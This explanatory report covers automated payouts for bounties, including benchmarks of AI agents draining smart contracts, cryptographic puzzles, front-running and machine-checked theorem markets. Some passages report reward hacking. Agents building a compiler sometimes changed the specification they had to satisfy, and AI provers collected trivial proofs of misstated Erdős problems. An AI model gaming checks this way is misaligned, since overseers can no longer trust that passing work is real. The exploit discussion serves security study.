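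Some of those thefts were public knowledge before the models' training ended, so the models may have read how to do them. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited later. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded in 19 of these 34 cases, worth up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 alone succeeded in 13 of the 20 cases after June 2025, worth $3.7 million.

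The researchers found that the best models' simulated takings doubled about every 1.3 months over a year. But two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million, so that trend depends heavily on how thoroughly each model emptied them. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus attacked every pool that the same flaw affected. Across the benchmark, an attack's earnings depended mainly on how much money the contract held and had no clear relation to the attack's complexity.

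Somebody had already found the flaws in all of these contracts. To test whether agents could find new ones, the researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 altogether. In one contract, a function meant to estimate a user's rewards actually added coins to the caller's balance. In the other, anyone could claim trading fees if the rightful recipient's address was blank.

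One GPT-5 scan cost $1.22 on average, and the whole search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. This supports the earlier point that an attacker can avoid most of the work of sorting real flaws from false ones. Nobody had to read through thousands of reports, because a successful attack showed up as money in the simulated account. The profit was small, but an attacker could improve on this crude search by skipping unpromising contracts. Costs are also falling. Over about six months and four generations of Claude models, the same computing budget came to buy about 3.4 times as many successful attacks.

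An anonymous volunteer rescued the money at risk from the first flaw. Four days after the agent found the second, an attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

### EVMbench and its critics

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presented a second benchmark on 18 February 2026, built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm. Most of the tasks came from public contests in which people look for flaws in contracts before launch. Agents have to find flaws, repair them, or use them to drain contracts on a private test blockchain. In the announcement, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on draining contracts, against 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that the official paper gives a slightly higher figure, 72.2%, and lists 120 flaws in the benchmark instead of 117.

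Agents did better at draining contracts than at finding or repairing flaws. OpenAI suggests that this is because the goal is so explicit: the agent can keep trying until the money is gone. (The benchmark is itself a checker that an agent might fool, and its developers tried to cheat their own graders before releasing it.)

OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that sells security audits, raised two objections within two weeks. Most of the contest reports dated from 2024 and 2025, so the models had probably seen them in training. The firm also examined some of the newest flaws in the benchmark and concluded that at least four of those rated "high severity" couldn't be exploited. One supposedly let a user cancel an order twice and collect two refunds, but the contract blocks the second cancellation.

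A mistaken entry in the answer key can earn an agent credit for "finding" a flaw that isn't there, but it can't help an agent drain a contract, because the grader checks whether the money moved. The complaint about invalid flaws therefore has little bearing on the 72.2% score, but the complaint about training data could still affect it.

Peng and colleagues, some of whom work at the security firm BlockSec, tested how much training data mattered. They collected 22 real thefts that took place after every model in their study was released. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade. Five agents then each tried to carry out all 22 thefts, with six hours per theft, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. Agents spent most of their time reading code and looking up balances, gave up after failed transactions, or couldn't put together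 the sequence of loans, approvals and trades that an attack required.

This is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where agents succeeded in more than half of the thefts that took place after their training. Differences in the conditions might explain some of the gap. On SCONE-bench, an agent started with a million of the blockchain's coins and succeeded if any of up to eight tries worked. Peng and colleagues' agents also had to obtain the coins they needed for the attack, often through flash loans. No one has run the same agents on the same thefts under both sets of rules, so it is unknown how much each difference matters.

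Their result also dates from early March 2026. In their rerun of EVMbench's original draining tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 61.1%, and they ran most configurations only once. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the 0% offers little reassurance to a payer planning for late 2026. People can also help an agent with what it can't do alone. In an EVMbench experiment that Peng and colleagues cite, hints raised one agent's score on draining contracts from 65.2% to 95.7%.

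None of these studies documents a real theft by an AI agent acting alone. The person who took the $1,000 in fees may or may not have used one.

### What carries over to bounties

A price oracle reports a fact about a market and a bounty checker judges an entry, but both can be correct and still release money for nothing of value. Mango's oracle reported real trades, and a proof checker can correctly accept a proof of a badly worded theorem. Greater accuracy would not fix either problem, because the flaw is in the specification of what to check.

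The amount at stake matters for automated payouts too. Attackers took more from contracts that held more, and Opus 4.5 earned extra by reusing one flaw wherever it could. A payer who puts hundreds of bounties behind one checker creates the same opportunity. Like a borrowing cap, a limit on the total that the checker can release limits losses even from attacks nobody has thought of yet.

Averaging a price over time can protect an oracle because a manipulated price is usually wrong only briefly. Rerunning a proof checker doesn't protect a bounty in the same way, because a checker with a bug will accept the same false proof every time. Using several checkers can help, but only if they don't share the bug, just as taking prices from three exchanges could protect Mango only if one buyer couldn't move the price on all three.

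Moving a price takes more money in a bigger market, so a lender can reduce the risk of an attack by accepting only heavily traded coins. Finding a bug in a checker, however, takes the same effort whether the checker controls $500 or $5 million. Traders also profit from correcting a false price, but when a checker accepts a bad entry, no one earns anything by correcting the mistake unless the payer has arranged a reward.

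Bounty payers have some advantages over lenders. They can publish terms that state what they are paying for, which Mango had failed to do. Subramanian's reasoning suggests that this could matter in court, although no ruling here concerned a bounty. Bounty payers can also wait before paying. The security writer Bruce Schneier has long argued that a human process is "actually a security feature" (*AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, 2025). A lending contract can rarely include one, because prices change by the second and borrowers want the money immediately. A proof stays valid, so a bounty payer has time to have someone read it first.

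## How do cryptographic puzzles with rewards pay out, and who can take the money?

A payer doesn't need a human to review answers when passing the check is the same as doing the task, as in many cryptographic puzzles. But a correct check doesn't guarantee that the money goes to the person who found the answer.

### Two inputs with the same hash

Every hash function, or fingerprinting function, has collisions, because there are more possible inputs than fingerprints, but nobody can feasibly find one if the function is secure. The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd (2013), in *REWARD offered for hash collisions for SHA1, SHA256, RIPEMD160 and others*, put bounties on five hash functions. A short script guarded each one. It took two inputs, a and b, and released the coins if

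a ≠ b and H(a) = H(b).

There was no judge or deadline, and anyone could add to the pot. Todd also set up a toy bounty to show that the scripts worked. It used the absolute value in place of a hash, and he collected it with 1 and −1.

SHA-1 was the weakest of the real hash functions. *SHA-1 Collisions*, by Team Cinnamon, recounts that researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI announced the first SHA-1 collision on 23 February 2017 and published two different PDF files with the same hash. Someone collected Todd's SHA-1 bounty of 2.48 bitcoins the same day, according to *Computational Puzzle*. The bounty's script accepted only inputs of up to 520 bytes, but the first 320 bytes of the two PDFs already collided, so any reader could submit those bytes. Todd thought a reader had probably done so, because the researchers would have claimed the money before they published.

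The bounty was worth about $2,900, too little to pay for the research, since Todd had cited an estimated cost of $2.77 million for finding a SHA-1 collision. It made more sense as a public warning, because a claim would show everyone that the function had failed. That warning could come before any theft was possible, because a collision alone is generally not enough to steal bitcoins, as Todd (2014) noted in *Sony finding SHA1 collisions?*.

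### Keys of graded difficulty

Anyone can spend a bitcoin if they know its private key, a number of up to 256 bits. Software computes a public key from the private key, then hashes the public key to get an address. To spend coins from an ordinary address, the spender publishes the public key and a signature made with the private key. The network checks that the signature is valid, but this check doesn't identify who made it.

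According to ForkLog's *What are Bitcoin puzzles?* (2023), an unknown person sent 32.9 bitcoins to 256 addresses on 15 January 2015. The first address received a thousandth of a bitcoin, the second two thousandths, and so on. The private keys were deliberately weak. The nth key was a string of zeros followed by a 1 and n − 1 random bits, so each key took about twice as long to find as the one before. Solvers claimed the first 20 rewards almost at once, but the 40th took two weeks and the 47th took seven months.

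The creator later raised the rewards about tenfold. In July 2023, 75 unsolved puzzles held 969 bitcoins, then worth about $29.4 million. The creator had also deliberately revealed the public keys of every fifth address. A solver who has only an address must try private keys one at a time, but with the public key, known methods need only about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys. The puzzles therefore show how far both kinds of search have progressed.

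Payouts don't show who searched for the keys. The puzzle's creator has known every key since 2015 and could take back the remaining coins at any time. That withdrawal would look the same as a solution.

### What reportedly happened to puzzle 66

The 66th key was one of 2⁶⁵ possibilities, about 37 billion billion. Trying them all at a billion keys a second would take more than a thousand years. But the solver had to publish the public key to collect the reward, and once the public key is known, the square-root methods need only about six billion steps, which take seconds.

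In April 2024, the GitHub user gitconsumer pointed out in *Bitcoin puzzles in lower ranges (starting with 66 as of now)* that bots were watching the puzzle's address. When a solver tried to collect, a bot could work out the private key and send a competing payment with a higher fee. The user asked for a rule that a replacement payment must go to the same destination. A developer answered that even if Bitcoin's main software enforced this, miners could still accept the payment that earned them more.

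In September 2024 somebody took the 6.6 bitcoins, worth about $400,000. Members of the puzzle community soon reported that a bot had beaten the real solver to the money, and pointed to an earlier transaction that miners had never confirmed. The web page that showed this transaction has since disappeared, and the blockchain doesn't record unconfirmed transactions. The story fits the warning closely, but the blockchain alone can't confirm it, because the payment would look the same if the solver had collected without interference or the creator had taken the money back.

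### Front-running

Front-running means taking someone's gain by seeing their pending transaction and getting one's own processed first. It is possible because transactions usually wait in public view until a miner adds them to a block, and miners generally prefer those with higher fees.

Todd's bounties were open to the simplest form of theft because the script didn't tie a solution to an address. A bystander could copy the two inputs and send the coins elsewhere. In the puzzle transaction, the signature covers the destination, so a bystander can't reuse it for another address. To take the coins, the bystander has to find the private key, which is easy for a short key once the public key is revealed.

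If several bots can take the same reward, each has a reason to outbid the others until the fee approaches the reward, and the miner gets most of the money. Protos' *Mempool bots battle over compromised BTC* describes such a contest over coins sent to a wallet whose private key was a number visible in the public ledger. In another case, a suspected thief paid exactly 60% of 139.42 stolen bitcoins as a fee. An analyst quoted by The Block suggested that the wallet had a weak key and that the thief set a high fee to beat rivals.

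Miners can also take the reward. Todd advised claimants to mine the block containing their claim, but warned that other miners might still replace that block and collect the money if the bounty was large enough.

### Commit and reveal

A contract can protect solvers by requiring them to commit to a solution before it becomes public. Suppose a solver has a solution s, a payout address A and a long random number r.

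1. The solver computes the fingerprint c = H(s, A, r) and publishes only c.
2. The solver waits for enough new blocks to make c practically impossible to remove from the ledger.
3. The solver publishes s, A and r. The contract recomputes the fingerprint, confirms that c is old enough, checks s and pays A.

A bystander who first sees s in the third step cannot have committed to it earlier. Including A prevents a bystander from claiming the reward by copying c and later the reveal. The random number prevents anyone from guessing likely solutions and testing them against c. The required wait must also be longer than any delay an attacker could impose on the solver's reveal. Otherwise the attacker could read s while the reveal was pending, commit to it and collect first.

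Proofgold, a cryptocurrency with bounties for machine-checked theorems, uses this method. Its users can publish a proof only after the network has sufficiently confirmed a commitment to it (Brown, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2022, *Proofgold*). The same rule would fix the copying problem that Fomin conceded in TheoremMarketplace. Todd couldn't have added the rule to the hash bounties, because a Bitcoin script can't look up an earlier commitment elsewhere in the ledger.

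### Paying for a solution before seeing it

Commit and reveal makes the solution public. A buyer who wants to keep it private faces a different problem, because the seller won't hand over the solution before being paid and the buyer won't pay before knowing it is correct.

The Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell proposed a way around this in 2011, known as a zero-knowledge contingent payment. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The seller encrypts the solution with a key k and sends the buyer the encrypted file, the hash h = H(k), and a proof that the file contains a valid solution that k will unlock. The buyer checks the proof, then locks coins in a transaction that pays the seller only for publishing a key whose hash is h. The buyer uses the published key to decrypt the file, or gets the coins back if the seller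 doesn't publish it by a deadline. Bystanders can see the key too, but they don't have the file, and they can't redirect the payment because it also requires the seller's signature.

In February 2016 Maxwell used this method to buy the solution to a Sudoku puzzle from the developer Sean Bowe for 0.1 bitcoin. Maxwell's computer verified the proof, so the Bitcoin network only had to check a hash, a signature and a deadline.

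The early version's proofs needed a set of starting parameters. Anyone who generated them could forge proofs, so the buyer generated them to guard against a dishonest seller. In 2017 Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues showed in *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited* that a dishonest buyer could choose faulty parameters that made the seller's proof leak information about the solution, then leave without paying. A seller can prevent this by checking the parameters first, but the original code didn't.

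### Who broke the key in the Q-Day Prize?

Bitcoin's signatures rely on elliptic curves, which make it easy to compute a public key from a private one. No one has publicly shown a feasible way to do the reverse, but a sufficiently large quantum computer could do it using Shor's algorithm. In 2025 the startup Project Eleven offered one bitcoin to whoever broke the largest elliptic-curve key on a quantum computer by 5 April 2026. The rules allowed keys of up to 25 bits and banned classical shortcuts, according to The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Contest Offers 1 Bitcoin for Cracking Encryption With Shor’s Algorithm* (2025).

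On 24 April 2026, Project Eleven awarded the prize to Giancarlo Lelli for finding a 15-bit key, one of 32,767 possibilities, and called it the largest public demonstration of this kind of attack. Within hours, other developers had found the key without a quantum computer. Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator* reports that Yuval Adam took Lelli's program, replaced the quantum computer with an ordinary source of random numbers, and recovered the key in a similar number of attempts. Lelli had written in his own notes that random noise could be enough when the number of runs was large.

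The program turned the machine's outputs into possible keys, and an ordinary computer tested them. If there are n possible keys and the program makes N random guesses, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ᴺ.

With 32,767 keys and 100,000 guesses, that is about 95%. With a 256-bit key it would be practically zero.

In *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*, Craig Gidney (2026) writes that he had warned the organisers about this almost a year earlier and declined to enter. He thought that Lelli's quantum circuit looked correct, but that 1996 hardware would have produced the same result. Current quantum computers make about one error per thousand operations, while an attack on a key of practical size needs billions of operations. The organisers first replied that three independent experts had judged the entries against a rubric set in advance, and that Lelli had followed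 the rules. By 26 April they had accepted the criticism.

Nobody disputed that the key was correct, but Project Eleven wanted evidence of how someone had found it. A correct key can't provide that evidence when an ordinary computer can find the key by trying every possibility. A better test would have been to rerun each entry with random numbers in place of the quantum computer's output and reject any entry that still succeeded.

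### Factoring with coding agents

RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only if nobody can factor the product of two large primes. RSA Laboratories once offered cash for factoring a published list of such products, but withdrew the prizes in 2007. In September 2026, AI coding agents helped set factoring records for numbers far too large to factor by lucky guessing.

The record for factoring these numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. It was then broken twice in 16 days, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source programs to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines. Weis said 1024-bit keys were now within reach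 of many organisations with large fleets of these processors.

These records came from better engineering of known methods, but AI has also found new attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Schneier's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) quotes a benchmark announcement reporting a previously unknown attack that recovers keys from the cipher SpoC.

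An automated bounty could pay more easily for attacks that are practical to run than for those that aren't. If an attack recovers a key within hours, a checker can test it on a fresh key. When an attack is faster than earlier ones but still too slow to run, somebody has to check the reasoning behind it. A machine-checked proof can help, but only if the statement it proves correctly describes the improvement.

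### Coins as a standing reward

Anyone who can derive a private key from a public key can spend the coins it controls. A breakthrough therefore brings a reward without a sponsor or a judge's approval. Project Eleven counts about 6.9 million bitcoins in wallets with visible public keys. At roughly $77,000 each, the price in late April 2026, they were worth more than $500 billion. A thief could not collect that much, because a wave of thefts would probably destroy confidence in the coins before the thief could sell them. Todd similarly warned in 2013 that claiming a bounty on the hash functions Bitcoin depends on might reduce the bounty's value.

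Attackers can take money without breaking the cipher if they can find badly generated keys. In July 2026 thieves began emptying wallets created with Coldcard, a device for storing private keys. A 2021 software change had left some wallets with only about 40 bits of randomness instead of 128, according to Bitcoin Optech (2026). With about 1.1 trillion possibilities to search, the owners had unknowingly created something like the easier Bitcoin puzzles, and whoever found a key could take their savings. Several developers quickly reproduced the attack with the help of AI models. By 3 August the reported losses were about $116 million, according to Fortune (2026).

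Some owners then faced the same problem as the solver of puzzle 66, because moving their coins to safety could expose a weak key. According to Bitcoin News' *What a week, amiright?*, the mining company MARA opened a service that let these owners send transactions directly to miners instead of broadcasting them to the whole network. This hides the transaction from bots, but the owner has to trust the miner.

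On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies reported the findings to the US government and are withholding their methods. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

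CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the findings break or only weaken them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, Ma (2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, warning people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Bitcoin uses elliptic curves, but that doesn't establish that the findings affect it.

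The statement does show why an unclaimed reward is weak evidence that a cipher is safe. People who find a weakness may report it privately, keep it for espionage or wait for a bigger target. Taking the coins could also alert everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries over months before telling the public.

In May 2026 Amon Bazongo proposed turning Bitcoin's exposed coins into an official prize for quantum code-breakers. Anyone who captured coins would keep 10% of them immediately, and the rest would go into a fund that paid proven quantum attackers over time. The developer Murch (2026), in *What if we let Quantum Hunters get Bitcoin rewards ?*, replied that Bazongo hadn't explained why this would benefit Bitcoin. The proposal would also run into the problem that spoiled the Q-Day Prize, which is that a valid signature can't show whether the spender used a quantum computer,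 a mathematical discovery or a stolen key, or was the owner.

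## What happened to markets that paid for machine-checked theorems?

A payer who wants a theorem proved usually doesn't care how the solver found the proof, so theorem bounties avoid the problem that spoiled the Q-Day Prize. Programmers have been building markets for machine-checked proofs since at least 2014, but some solvers have been paid without proving anything the payer wanted.

### Proof Market

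Proof Market was a website created by Yoichi Hirai that paid bitcoin for proofs in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. Anyone could post a statement and attach a bounty. Whoever proved the statement received the bounty and could also charge for a look at the proof, which the site kept secret until somebody paid.

Hirai offered 0.999 bitcoin for a proof of False, and a solver claimed it on 3 January 2014. The site rejected entries that contained certain risky commands, but this entry didn't need any. It defined a new statement, also called False, that was true by definition, and proved that instead. *Blockchains* (Hirai, 2017), a set of slides, reproduces the site's announcement, which said that somebody had earned the money "by changing the meaning of False" and added "Well deserved". A new bounty on False followed.

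This trick exposed a flaw in the website, not in Coq. The solver wrote to Hirai to take credit and still hoped to show that Coq itself was inconsistent. According to Hirai, it did turn out that any statement could be proved in Coq, and Hirai closed the site.

Hirai's slides document only one payment for a proof of False, but members of the Lean forum remember more losses. In *Is there a bounty system?* (Khoriaty, 2024), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalled that whenever somebody found a proof of False, all the bounties were claimed at once, and he had the impression that the organisers eventually gave up. Mario Carneiro also remembered that people had broken the system too often. Both were recalling events from a decade earlier.

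Hirai concluded, "I trust bounties more than proof checkers." In 2017, after proving a smart contract correct, Hirai put 1,000 ether into it and invited people to try to take the money. This bounty was a test of the proof, unlike those on Proof Market, which were paid for supplying a proof.

### Proofgold

Proofgold, a cryptocurrency that anonymous developers announced in June 2020, builds the proof checker into its blockchain software. Every computer on the network checks each proof, so nobody has to trust an oracle. But a proof that took hours to check would hold up the whole network, so Proofgold limits the size of each proof and the computation allowed for checking it.

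A proof must fit into one block of at most 500 kilobytes. A solver with a longer proof must shorten it or split it into smaller results and publish them in separate blocks. The checker also keeps a counter that rises with every step of computation and rejects the document if the counter reaches 150 million. For example, substituting for x in the expression "r x x" adds at least five to the counter. Brown and colleagues explain that this limit stops "poison proofs", which look short but expand during checking into expressions too large for any computer. The limits also exclude some valid proofs.

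Proofgold limits the damage from a contradiction by keeping theories separate. A theory is a set of basic terms and axioms that a user publishes, and results from one theory can't be used directly in another. If one theory turns out to be inconsistent, a solver could claim every bounty in it but none in the others. This is safer than a market in which one proof of False would let a solver claim every bounty. But users published most of their documents in a single theory. All the theories also depend on the same core checker, so a bug in it could still affect every bounty.

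For the first 5,000 blocks, the software automatically put half of each block's reward as a bounty on a randomly generated statement, so that newcomers could earn coins by proving theorems. It placed the last of these bounties in December 2020, and by May 2022 solvers had resolved 38% of the statements. Brown and colleagues take the other 62% as a sign of how hard the problems were, but the network was also little known, so few people may have tried. Random statements avoid the specification gap because they have no intended meaning that the formal version could miss, but they also have no buyer who needs the answer.

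### SPRIG

Proofgold accepts only complete formal proofs, which are much longer than the proofs mathematicians normally write. *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (Carré, Gabriel and colleagues, 2021) proposed SPRIG, a protocol that requires detail only where somebody doubts a step.

The solver publishes a sketch, which is a short list of formal statements leading to the theorem, and puts down a stake. Anyone who doubts that a statement follows from the earlier ones can request more detail, but risks losing money if the request is frivolous. The solver answers with a more detailed list of statements for that step, which others can question in turn. If the dispute reaches the lowest level, the solver must supply a machine-checkable proof of the disputed step. A smart contract enforces deadlines and pays whoever was right.

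Checking only the disputed steps can save a lot of work. If each step breaks down into ten smaller ones and there are four levels, the full proof has 10,000 steps at the bottom. Following one dispute all the way down exposes only 40 statements and requires one machine-checked proof.

SPRIG relies on someone looking for errors. If nobody questions a false step before the deadline, the contract treats the proof as valid, so SPRIG faces the verifier's dilemma. It also doesn't check whether the top-level theorem is the one the payer wanted, because every dispute takes that statement as given.

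### The argument over TheoremMarketplace

When Fomin announced TheoremMarketplace in November 2024, Carneiro objected to the whole idea of paying automatically for Lean proofs, arguing that a blockchain would increase the need for trust rather than reduce it, because "every piece of code is its own bug bounty". People who collaborate on a large Lean proof rarely worry that a colleague will slip in a false axiom, but on a blockchain they would have to worry about this.

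Carneiro's second objection was that Lean is hard to defend against someone determined to cheat, because its developers built it to help people write mathematics and users can extend it with their own programs. For a blockchain, Carneiro recommended much simpler checkers, such as Metamath or Carneiro's own Metamath Zero. Carneiro also thought that money could make a satisfactory answer less likely, since people would first consider how to get around the rules. Volunteers already answered most questions on the forum for free.

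Fomin accepted much of this. When Geoffrey Irving remarked that every bounty was a bounty on False, Fomin first disagreed, then agreed and said that the test was meant to invite such attacks. Fomin planned to start with play money, move to tiny sums and commission a security audit if the project became serious. But Fomin didn't want to switch to a simpler checker just because it was safer, since mathematicians were already using Lean and a market in a language they didn't use would have helped few of them.

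Bolton Bailey thought that enough work could make Lean secure for this purpose, but worried that users might believe someone had done the work when nobody had. Bailey also suggested delaying all payouts by about a week, so that people could stop them if a proof of False appeared.

The early record supports Carneiro on the difficulty. Lean experts broke Fomin's first checker and that of a sister project, Code with Proofs. Both projects then adopted a stricter tool, SafeVerify. In December 2025, its developer knew of no successful attack on it, but people found one within days, and Fomin planned to replace it too.

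### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

In January 2026 another forum member, Jason Rute, proposed combining several independent checkers and thought the result would be very secure. Rute still doubted that a bounty system would work, because a payer could misstate the theorem and lose the money to a valid proof of the misstated version.

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 errors. In 252 cases (87%), the English was accurate but somebody translated it wrongly into Lean. In another 23, the English left out a condition that specialists take for granted. The remaining 16 errors were in the English source itself. For Erdős Problem 1054, a misplaced bracket changed the question. In another case, the source left out that the question was only about sufficiently large numbers, and the Lean version covered small ones too.

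Questions that ask for a value create another problem. Suppose a bounty asks the solver to supply the value of 1/2 × 2. With fractions the answer is 1, but Lean's division of whole numbers rounds down, so 1/2 is 0 and the answer is 0. In an early form of such questions, the solver's answer could determine which kind of number Lean used, and so what the question meant. The library now fixes the kind of number first. Lean can still check only that an answer is correct, not that it is informative, so if a question asks for the smallest number with some property, "the smallest number with that property" counts as a correct answer.

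### Erdős problems that AI solved too easily

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Since late 2025, AI systems have proved many of the formal versions of these problems. In several cases the proof was valid, but the problem as stated was easier than intended.

On 30 November 2025, news reached the Lean forum that Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, had solved Erdős Problem 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to check the statement before everyone got excited. Bloom explained within hours that Erdős had posed two versions. Aristotle had proved the easier one, which came from two obscure 1997 collections, and its proof didn't appear to help with the harder one in the original paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have written the question down wrongly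 in 1997. The Lean statement also contained an unintended assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't need it.

The mathematician John Baez reported that Aristotle had found a trivial proof of Problem 480 by exploiting an error in its translation into a formal statement. He mentioned this while correcting an earlier post about which company's AI had solved Erdős problems.

Problem 728, whose original English was flawed, asks for whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b not too small compared with n, such that

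a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)! and a + b > n + C log n.

Here n! is the product of the whole numbers up to n, and C is a given constant. The trivial solution sets both a and b equal to n. Both products are then n! n!, and a + b is 2n, which exceeds n + C log n once n is large enough. The corrected version also requires a + b to stay below n + C′ log n for any larger constant C′, which rules out the trivial solution when C′ is small.

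*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a case in which the website's wording of a problem was too vague to tell whether a proof settled the intended question. Kevin Barreto announced that proof, by Aristotle, on 4 January 2026. After further discussion and help from GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle produced a second proof two days later, which the website's community accepted as a full solution.

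AI helped expose a mistake in the wording of Problem 918. The problem asks for a huge graph (a network of points and lines) in which every subgraph of a certain size needs a particular infinite number of colours. Erdős wrote "at most" that number in one paper but left out "at most" in another. Without those words, no such graph can exist, because a subgraph with no lines needs only one colour. Commenters on the website noticed this, and Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a stricter reading of the problem.

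None of these accounts mentions a prize. An automated bounty on the original formal version of Problem 480 would have paid for a trivial proof, and one on Problem 124 would have paid for an answer to the easier question. In each case, people worked out what the proof meant only after the checker had accepted it.

Such proofs are common enough that *Formal Conjectures* uses them to check its problem statements. Its maintainers regularly run AI provers on the whole library, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find errors in the statements. A payer who put bounties on a large, unvetted list of open problems should therefore expect many of the first claims to be for misstated problems.

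Some bounties could also pay for old results because, as *From Solvers to Research* notes, a proof assistant doesn't establish that a result is new. Of 100 supposedly open statements that *Formal Conjectures* set aside as a test, 17 have since moved to the solved list, and three of those had already been settled in the literature.

Formal checking still filters out many invalid proofs. DeepMind asked its AI for ordinary written solutions to problems that Bloom's website listed as open, and experts judged 200 of the candidates. Only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026). A proof assistant would have rejected the invalid arguments automatically, leaving people to check whether the valid ones answered the right question.

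### How payers can catch a bad statement

The simplest precaution is not to let the solver write the theorem statement. Boris Alexeev wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits" when using Aristotle to formalise a proof for Erdős Problem 367, as Terence Tao recounts in a post quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

It is safer still if other people have written and examined the statement beforehand. *Formal Conjectures* already contained a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, when OpenAI proved in 2026 that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. OpenAI used the library's statement and changed only technical details such as notation. The proof covers two of the four results that count as solutions under the official description. People at the institute,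 not a checker, decide whether to award the million-dollar prize.

Sharing statements also spreads the work of checking them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* reused the *Formal Conjectures* versions of 50 of its 68 problems, so corrections to that library can benefit both projects.

Before funding a statement, a payer can also test it by proving simple facts that should follow from its definitions and by paying to run an AI prover that looks for shortcuts. In the library's tests, AlphaProof Nexus, a more powerful system built around AlphaProof, cost up to $100 per problem, which is a large expense for a $500 bounty but a small one for a $50,000 bounty. A solver with a better prover may still find shortcuts that the payer's prover missed.

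Another idea is to pay for either a proof or a disproof. *FrontierMath Erdős* accepts both, and Proofgold's bounties allow it. This prevents a false conjecture from locking up the money forever, but it can make a misstatement more expensive. If TheoremMarketplace had also paid for disproofs, the first person to notice the error in Bailey's bounty on π could have taken the money. Bailey noticed the mistake moments after posting and added what seemed to be a correct version, but couldn't withdraw the first.

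### Competing on cost while a theorem stays fixed

In July 2026 the investment firm Paradigm opened a contest that requires a proof for entry but ranks entries by something else. *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler* (2026) invites people to improve Solidus, a compiler that turns programs into instructions for the Ethereum blockchain. A Lean theorem states that the compiled program behaves like the original. Entrants may rewrite the compiler as long as that exact theorem still has a proof.

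The score is the total gas, Ethereum's measure of computation, needed to install and run a private set of test contracts. An entry takes the record if it lowers the total by at least 0.1%. The contest started on 22 July with a score of about 90.7 million. By 30 July, 13 records had brought it down to about 60.8 million, a reduction of 33%. Many entrants built on the previous record, which they could do without trusting its author's code. The leaderboard brings recognition, but Paradigm mentions no cash prize.

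According to the contest page, an entry is "correct by construction" if the proof passes. But *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* warns that entrants will probably be able to exploit subtle gaps to improve their scores or introduce unnoticed problems. The theorem covers only what its model of Ethereum includes. It guarantees that compiled programs behave correctly, but not that the compiler can handle every program or that the compiled programs will be cheap to run. Hidden tests cover those two points, and Paradigm publishes only the total score, which makes it harder to tailor an entry to individual tests.

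Paradigm started a second contest, Spec Hunt, which awards points for finding places where its formal description of the Solidity programming language differs from the language's actual behaviour. A program tests each reported difference, and an AI agent then corrects the description or passes the case to a person. The points give people a reason to report gaps in the specification, but they may not be enough if a gap is worth money elsewhere.

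The compiler itself took AI agents about 1,700 hours, which would have cost roughly $150,000 at standard prices. No person read or wrote any of its code. But people had to decide which changes to the specification were acceptable, because leaving that to the agents tended to cause "drift or reward-hacking". The agents could change both the program and the specification it had to satisfy, and changing the specification was sometimes easier.

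### Is anyone paying real money?

OpenMath, a market that the Shentu blockchain runs with the security company CertiK, pays CTK, Shentu's cryptocurrency, for proofs. Shentu Chain's *OpenMath Learn Doc* explains that anyone can post a theorem with a deposit of at least 1 CTK, and others can add to the reward. Under the platform's commit-and-reveal process, a solver commits to a proof and then has 15 minutes to submit it. The platform then checks the proof automatically and credits the reward.

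OpenMath began with Rocq and has since added Lean, according to CertiK (2025). CertiK also sponsored a proof competition on the platform for students and researchers in China. A separate promotion, CertiK's *OpenMath*, advertised 17,750 CTK in rewards but gave no launch date. CertiK's announcement gives no figures for solvers' earnings, so OpenMath shows that a market can offer real rewards, but not yet that many people want to use one.

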